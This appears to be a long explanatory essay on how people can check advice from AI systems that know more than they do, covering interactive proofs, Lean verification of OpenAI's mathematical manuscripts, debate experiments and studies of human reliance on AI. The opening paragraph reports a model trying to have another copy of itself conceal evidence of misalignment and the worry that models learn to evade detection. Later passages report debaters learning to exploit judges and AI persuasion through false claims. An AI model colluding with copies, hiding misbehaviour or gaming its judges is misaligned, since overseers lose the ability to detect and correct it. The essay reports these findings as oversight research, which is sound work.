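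A later model's cleaner record might not mean that it behaves better. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's reports included cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. An honest model and one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly would both have clean records, so evaluators can't tell them apart from the record alone. METR thinks that testing a model before its release can't settle this either, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

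## Whether an answer can be checked by someone who knows less than its source

If people can't tell from a clean record whether an adviser is honest or hides its misbehaviour, they may do better to test its answer. They can accept an answer that passes a good enough test even if it comes from a known liar. It is hard, though, to find a test that someone who knows less than the source can carry out.

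### Answers that come with a proof

Someone looking for the factors of 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. But anyone told that 8051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product.

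A certificate is information that lets someone check a claim without repeating the work of finding it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Anyone who can multiply can check them, so the source's reliability is irrelevant, even if it guessed the factors at random.

A certificate supports only the claim it was made for. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that 8051 isn't prime, but showing that 83 and 97 are prime takes a few more divisions. Many claims also have no known short certificate. It is easy to check that a timetable has no clashes, but showing that every timetable must have one may require searching every possibility. A surgeon who calls an operation the patient's best option makes this harder kind of claim, because it implies that no other option would be better.

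### Questioning the source

Where there is no certificate, the listener can sometimes ask questions that only a source telling the truth could keep answering correctly. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether they have changed places. The friend can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

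That is the chance that a cheat would pass. The chance that someone who has passed is a cheat also depends on what the colour-blind person believed beforehand. If they were 99% sure the friend was lying, 20 right answers should reduce the probability of a lie to about 1 in 10,600.

This game is an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues set out the theory in the 1980s, with a powerful "prover" who makes a claim and a much weaker "verifier" who questions the prover. A good protocol has two properties:

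- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover will very probably convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The ball game has the soundness that the calibration test for forecasters lacked. Knowing the rules and recognising that the game is a test don't help a cheat, who still can't tell how the coin fell.

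The guarantee holds only if the colour-blind person tosses the coin fairly, keeps the result hidden and records the answers correctly. A mirror behind them, for example, would let a cheat pass every round. The claim must also be precise, because the game tests only whether the friend can tell the balls apart. If both balls are red but one has a scratch, the friend can pass all 20 rounds, so the colour-blind person needs some other reason to think that the difference is one of colour.

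### When a person does the checking

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this theory to a person questioning a single AI model. The person asks for details of the model's argument and checks them. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed, and reject it if a check fails or they reach a fixed limit on rounds. They don't need to see inside the model or believe its account of how it reached the answer, because only checks on the claim itself count as evidence.

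The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but people do. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person carries out a check wrongly, and derive from them a limit on the chance that the person ever accepts a false claim, whatever the model does. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly.

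Extra checks catch more false claims but can also lead the person to reject more true ones. Suppose each check would expose a false claim at least half the time, the person gets 2% of checks wrong, and the model always answers adequately. With five checks, the person accepts a false claim at most 3.8% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. With 20 checks, the maximum chance of accepting a false claim falls to about 2 in a million, but the person may accept a true claim only 67% of the time.

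A check that exposes a false claim half the time is unusually powerful. In one of the paper's examples, an organiser tests whether a conference schedule meets all its requirements by checking one of them at random. If the schedule breaks only one of 20 requirements, the organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of missing the broken one below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20.

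Random checks save work when an error in one place shows up in many places. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in the usual way takes a million multiplications. To test a product supplied by someone else, one can multiply it by a random column of 0s and 1s, separately apply the two original matrices to the same column, and compare the results. This takes about 30,000 steps, and a wrong product fails at least half the time, wherever the error is. Using this example and assumed figures for mental effort, Zhang and colleagues show that a person might keep errors within chosen limits by running five random tests, but not by spending the same total effort on multiplying the matrices.

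Nobody knows how to choose questions that test advice about an operation so that bad advice is guaranteed to fail half of them, however the adviser answers. The theory also applies only to statements that are either true or false, and "this is the right operation for you" may be neither. A patient can still check parts of the advice, such as whether the scan report names the correct knee, but the theory puts no limit on the risk from the rest.

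There is little evidence yet on how well people would carry out such a review. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with AI models in both roles. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

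### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the theory's assumptions, because its claims can be exact and a computer can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so readers also look for remaining gaps. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems by its model Astra, with Lean proofs of all ten and no gaps.

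On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

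If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps or added axioms, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. The reader doesn't need to trust the model or understand the proof. Without such a check, even the developer may misjudge its model's work. In February, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be incorrect.

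People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so Lean will confirm that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. A reader who wants to rely on a Lean proof must understand the statement and every definition it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but understanding them may still take a specialist.

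A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's Astra a faulty proof of a true statement and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

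Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, announced in September, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up" in a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

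Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Despite the mismatch, a reader who has checked the formal statement and only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere is relying on a result that the Lean code does not support.

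Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. They prove that resolving the ambiguity in such texts is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. This result covers the worst case, and a mathematician can still compare a particular theorem with its formal version. *Unit* (2026) proposes to make such comparisons easier by giving each notion in the text one named definition in the formal proof, and each lemma or step one declaration. It offers this as help for a human reader, not as a test that could settle whether the two match.

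### What reviewers found in OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after it published them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint reports that OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only faults that somebody had noticed, and few people had had time to read much of the collection.

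Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That information matters much more for the papers without Lean proofs, because a reader who has to take a paper on trust needs to know how often the model produces a convincing but incorrect proof. A valid formal proof remains valid however many other problems the model failed to solve.

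Some of the papers were hard even for specialists to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage". Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A reader who can't follow a paper can still learn from a Lean proof that the theorem is true, but may not learn why.

Outsiders could not check a later result when it was announced. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until the proof's release, everyone else could only decide how far to trust OpenAI and the committee.

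### Debate

Most advice cannot be written in Lean, but a listener might still be able to judge it by hearing two experts argue, as Guerrero suggests for experts with opposing interests. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less decides which is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the central idea as the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

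The idea works well on a simple problem. Suppose two advisers disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers in a ledger, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The judge asks each adviser for the totals of the first half and the second half, and checks that they add up to that adviser's overall total. Since the overall totals differ, the advisers must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. An adviser who has told the truth throughout will always win, and the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and look up one entry.

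This method needs an honest adviser who can work out the truth about every part of an argument, and for many arguments nobody can. A dishonest debater may present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if the honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If one step out of 100 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

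Asking the honest debater about each step may not help either. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and, as far as anyone can tell, each is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others. The honest debater then has to agree that every step looks sound, even though the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Accepting the argument because each step looks sound would be similar to the mistake of the surgeon who overlooked 20 small risks.

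Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed more elaborate forms of debate. In their 2023 "doubly-efficient" version, the honest side needs only moderate computation, and a dishonest side gains no advantage from having vastly more. Their 2025 "prover-estimator" version is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. One side breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to identify the false one.

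These results apply to idealised judges. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged in 2018 that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges. Predictable biases are a particular risk because a debater could learn to exploit them.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can ask questions. The judge is in much the same position as a patient with a single doctor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

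Their own experiments used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life, with ten questions on each. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges were 507 non-experts, divided among several versions of the experiment. About half began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. They chose between the two statements before and after reading the arguments. The AI judges in this table received no instructions about what to believe.

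| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline under consultancy was not. But with the roughly 90 judges that the percentages imply, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The consultancy group also began ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. And the researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each subject verify them.

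In the combined data, judges who read a debate were right in 61% of all their final judgements and in 74% of those they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A listener could therefore act on a debate when it leaves them confident and look for other help when it doesn't.

Among AI judges, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and significantly reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but that could have been chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from mistaken beliefs. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the models probably already knew most of the relevant facts.

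Having several AI judges discuss a debate helped only when they were different models. A mix of seven models improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, but panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies didn't improve. In those panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority.

These questions resemble ordinary advice more than a theorem does, because the judges had to weigh arguments they couldn't fully check. The size of the improvement therefore matters. Suppose the patient in the running example held a debate about the diagnosis, and such debates gave the right verdict 57.6% of the time, whether or not the disease was present. A "yes" would raise the probability of disease from 25% to 31%, still below the one-third needed to justify the operation. At the weighted vote's accuracy of 65.3%, a "yes" would raise it to 39%, just enough to change the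 decision.

### Critics who help a judge reward good answers

AI developers could also use debate in training. A judge labels a model's answers as right or wrong, and the model is rewarded accordingly, so the judge's mistakes can teach it to give bad answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic makes these labels more accurate. One model, the proposer, answers a question and defends its answer. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges the answer. Neither speaker has to defend a view it rejects. The consultancy version has no critic.

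The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles for which they could establish the right answers. The judges could see each problem in full. The main score averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two.

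The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the three pairs that benefited, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

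Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they treat these conditions as a hypothesis and leave open whether the conditions hold in fields where no program can check the answer. They suggest how a patient might use a second doctor. If the second doctor says the first misread a date on the scan, the patient can look at the date. But if the second doctor says only that the tumour looks harmless, the patient has another opinion and no way to check it.

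Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward gaming than a standard method did.

### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

In a debate, neither side can concede. Jiang and colleagues tested a cooperative alternative in which two AI advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. The discussion lasts up to five turns and ends early if they agree. A weaker model then reads the discussion and chooses an answer. They used 620 difficult questions to which two models had independently given different answers, one of which was right.

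| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate opinions | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always following the better adviser | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets. Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers. Always following the better adviser would have been slightly more accurate than either method, but a judge would have had to know in advance which adviser was better.

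The judge also rarely had a dispute to settle in the cooperative version. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The method was meant to reduce a complicated dispute to one point that a weaker judge could check, but because the advisers nearly always agreed, most of the gain came from them correcting each other.

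Discussion between the advisers worked badly when they were persuaded of the wrong answer. On the hardest set of questions, judges were right only about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 held a discussion, compared with about 57% when they read the two models' separate opinions. A patient whose doctors have agreed on a diagnosis may therefore want to know what each doctor thought before they conferred.

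Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and say that either method would fail if they were dishonest. A patient can't safely make that assumption about two surgeons who both earn a fee for operating.

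## Whether people can tell good advice from bad when they cannot verify it

People often have no proof to check and no second adviser to argue the other side, so they must decide from the advice itself whether to accept it. Researchers test how well people do this using questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants don't.

### How much weight people give to advice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. If the answers are numbers, the size of the shift shows how much weight the person gave to the advice:

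weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked people to estimate how many chickpeas were in a jar that held 403. Someone who first guesses 300, is advised that there are 400, and settles on 350 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

Early experiments with human advisers, such as those by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, found that people stay too close to their own first answers even when the advice is good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, attribute this mainly to self-confidence, because people who feel more capable are less willing to take advice.

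How much accuracy people lose by underweighting advice depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the person and the adviser both make unbiased estimates with independent errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which halves the person's expected squared error, but a weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the expected squared error by 80%, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it by only 49%.

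Some people distrust algorithms in general, but laypeople often take advice from them readily, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Logg and others (2019), who found that professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

Bo and colleagues gave participants advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, deliberately mixing good advice with bad. When the advice differed noticeably from participants' first estimate, they moved towards it about 80% of the time and adopted it almost completely 33% of the time. But their average error hardly changed, rising from 45.7% to 47.0%. It would have been 29.0% if they had always kept whichever estimate was closer to the truth.

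### Relying more without judging better

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI system answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person accepts a fraction f of its answers without any idea which are right. The person will be right with probability 0.75f + 0.25(1 − f), or 0.25 + 0.5f. Accepting 80% of the answers instead of 70% raises the person's accuracy from 60% to 65%, even though they still can't tell which answers are right.

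*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with an AI system's verdict on each, and the researchers chose the listings so that the system was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

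| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Across all four groups, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in only 9.7%. Participants made the right decision about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

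They had some ability to spot mistakes, since they rejected 39% of the wrong verdicts but only 28% of the right ones. The first rate is 1.4 times the second, but overriding an adviser that is right 75% of the time improves accuracy only if the first rate is more than 3 times the second.

The richest display raised accuracy by about five points because people accepted more of the advice, good and bad. That helped because the AI was right most of the time. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

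Showing the separate verdicts affected decisions when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. Showing agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet the system was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not, so their agreement was no reason for extra confidence. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were more like Goldman's followers of a guru than independent witnesses.

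### Explanations, sources and warnings

In a study by Mishra and colleagues, explanations alone led participants to accept more right advice but didn't significantly change how well they rejected wrong advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one study, explanations also made answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. An AI may explain why it thinks a car is overpriced without giving the buyer any information that helps them check whether it is.

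Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies more consistently reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Sources make an answer easier to check, and an inconsistency may expose a fault without any further checking. But sources protect only people who look at them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to the source.

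Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more promising than a general warning that it can be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found that a notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, warnings about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. But in a study covering three kinds of task, describing where the system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately.

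Bo and colleagues compared three interventions in a randomised experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, and estimated the contents of two jars. Good and bad advice were about equally common. One group received plain advice, and the others received one of these versions:

- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem.
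- Highlighting marked the words that the model had been least certain of choosing.
- An implicit answer gave the argument but left the reader to draw the conclusion or do the final calculation.

These interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people tended to reject more good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and it did so on the LSAT questions but not on the jars. That result comes from only two LSAT questions and may not hold for others, and people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day. None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

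The highlighting had the least effect on reliance. A model can assign similar probabilities to two synonyms in a correct answer and high probabilities to every word of a wrong one. Plain statements of doubt may work better. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", reduced over-reliance when people were looking up information.

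Participants couldn't rely on their own confidence to detect mistakes either. In some of Bo and colleagues' conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they decided correctly. But the judges who read debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments were right more often when they were confident.

Other research is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They found that interventions had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

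### Advisers that sometimes decline to answer

An adviser that doubts its answer can also withhold it. This should improve the advice people do receive, but they may become less willing to accept it.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, usually received advice from an AI, and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

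The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. For the second group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. On two decisions picked the same way, the AI advised the first group to choose the alternative good option. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended switching to a good option, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

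| Participants | Accepted advice from an AI that always answered | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated financial expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI declined to answer, the effect on acceptance was significantly more positive among self-rated experts than among the others, whose small drop could have been chance. The self-rated experts made up only a quarter of the sample, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall acceptance was about 64% either way. Unlike self-rated expertise, how well people actually did before receiving advice did not predict how they responded when the AI declined to answer.

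The silences seem to have preserved the self-rated experts' willingness to listen rather than increased it. When their first answers were poor, experts with the AI that sometimes declined to advise accepted its advice 61% of the time before its first silence and 67% afterwards. With the other AI, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% after the equivalent point.

Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears out self-rated experts, because they keep having to weigh it against their own opinions. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to answer, but by the researchers' estimate, this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance. The AI that always answered may instead have annoyed them by recommending a switch from one good option to another. The researchers found no sign that disagreement had this effect, though with so few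 self-rated experts they could have missed it.

The experiment doesn't settle whether admitting ignorance earns trust. "No advice available" isn't an admission of ignorance, and the silences were random, so they gave no information about what the AI knew. Under Skipper's humility heuristic, by contrast, an admission is informative because good advisers are more likely to make one. Participants who believed the AI gave advice only when it could help had some reason to think better of that advice. But the silences did not raise the self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations detectably more than other people's. In other research that Wolczynski and colleagues describe, people generally disliked AI systems refusing to answer for safety reasons.

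So declining to answer some questions can make people who think they know the subject accept more of an adviser's advice, and may make other people accept slightly less. Even when people accept less advice, they may get more questions right. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of 60 easy questions and 52.5% of 40 hard ones, or 75% overall, and a person deciding alone is right 65% of the time on either kind. If the AI answers everything and the person accepts 73.4% of its advice at random, the person gets about 72 of the 100 questions right. If the AI answers only the easy questions, and the person accepts 68.1% of its advice at random and decides the hard ones alone, the person gets about 75 right. This gain depends on the AI identifying which of its answers are doubtful.

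### Persuasive advisers

The advice in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment was always sound, so anything that made people accept it helped them. But people may also accept bad advice because an adviser argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

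The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for them. Coaching against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers made an AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

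Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

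The AI also influenced people's actions more than human persuaders did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

These results don't show that people abandon well-founded beliefs whenever an AI argues with them, because a policy proposal has no correct answer and most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But someone deciding about an operation may have to act within days of hearing the argument, before its effect wears off.

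Visible reasoning could have a similar effect. Many AI systems display a "chain of thought", the steps that the model writes before its final answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this looks like human deliberation and so encourages people to treat the system as a mind worth deferring to, though they don't claim that it always increases deference and haven't tested the argument in an experiment. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be clear and persuasive yet misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A reader convinced by the steps may therefore be judging an argument that had little to do with the answer.

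People also respond to whether an adviser's reasons appeal to their own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. The largest share (40%) chose the adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This suggests that people want more from advisers than agreement, and that an adviser could make an unwelcome recommendation more attractive by describing it in terms of the listener's values. However, people may not follow the advice of the adviser they choose.

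### What this means for people who need advice

The track-record argument for preemption is for people who know how reliable their adviser is. Participants in the used-car experiment would have done better by never overruling the AI, but they received no feedback from which they could have learned how reliable it was, so the experiment does not clearly support the argument.

The best policy also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Participants rejected about 2.1 correct verdicts for every incorrect one. If accepting a wrong verdict did more than 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, their overrides would have been better than accepting every verdict. This could be the case for a patient whose doctor recommends a risky operation, if having it needlessly would do much more harm than declining it when it was needed.

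Most of these experiments also involved people with little expertise and little to lose. Mishra and colleagues paid participants a fixed £2.50, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. A patient with a week to decide can ask questions, read about the disease and see another doctor. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well people could judge advice if they tried harder.

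They are better evidence that feeling convinced is a poor guide to whether advice is right. People should therefore decide how far to trust an adviser from its record and incentives, if possible before they hear its arguments. They can then look for claims in those arguments that they can check. One claim that a patient can compare with the scan report is more useful for judging the advice than 37 that the patient can only read.

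## Deferring to AI systems that know more than people in some domains

An adviser's record is a better guide to its reliability than how convincing it sounds, but any record covers only certain kinds of question. This limit matters especially for AI systems, which can outdo every available human at one task and fail at another that seems no harder. A patient who wants to rely on such a system needs to know whether it can be an authority and on which questions.

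### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems may already be authorities. He borrows Jäger's definition, on which an authority is in a much better position than the listener to know about some domain and is able and prepared to help the listener learn about it, and the listener rightly recognises this. Lange thinks that superior reliability matters more for authority than having beliefs, which an AI system may lack. So a system that detects cancer on scans more accurately than doctors do could be an authority for them.

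Under preemption, the system's output would then replace the doctor's own reasons. Lange sees the appeal, since the system's accuracy is the main argument for following it. But he argues that the usual objections also become more serious:

- Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't.
- A system that also shapes what people read can entrench its own authority. It gives them fewer signs of failure than a human expert, who may hesitate or argue badly.
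- A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has nothing left to reason with.

The point about hesitation is less true now that many systems express doubt and show their reasoning. But as Sun pointed out, an explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view. He says a user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

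- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
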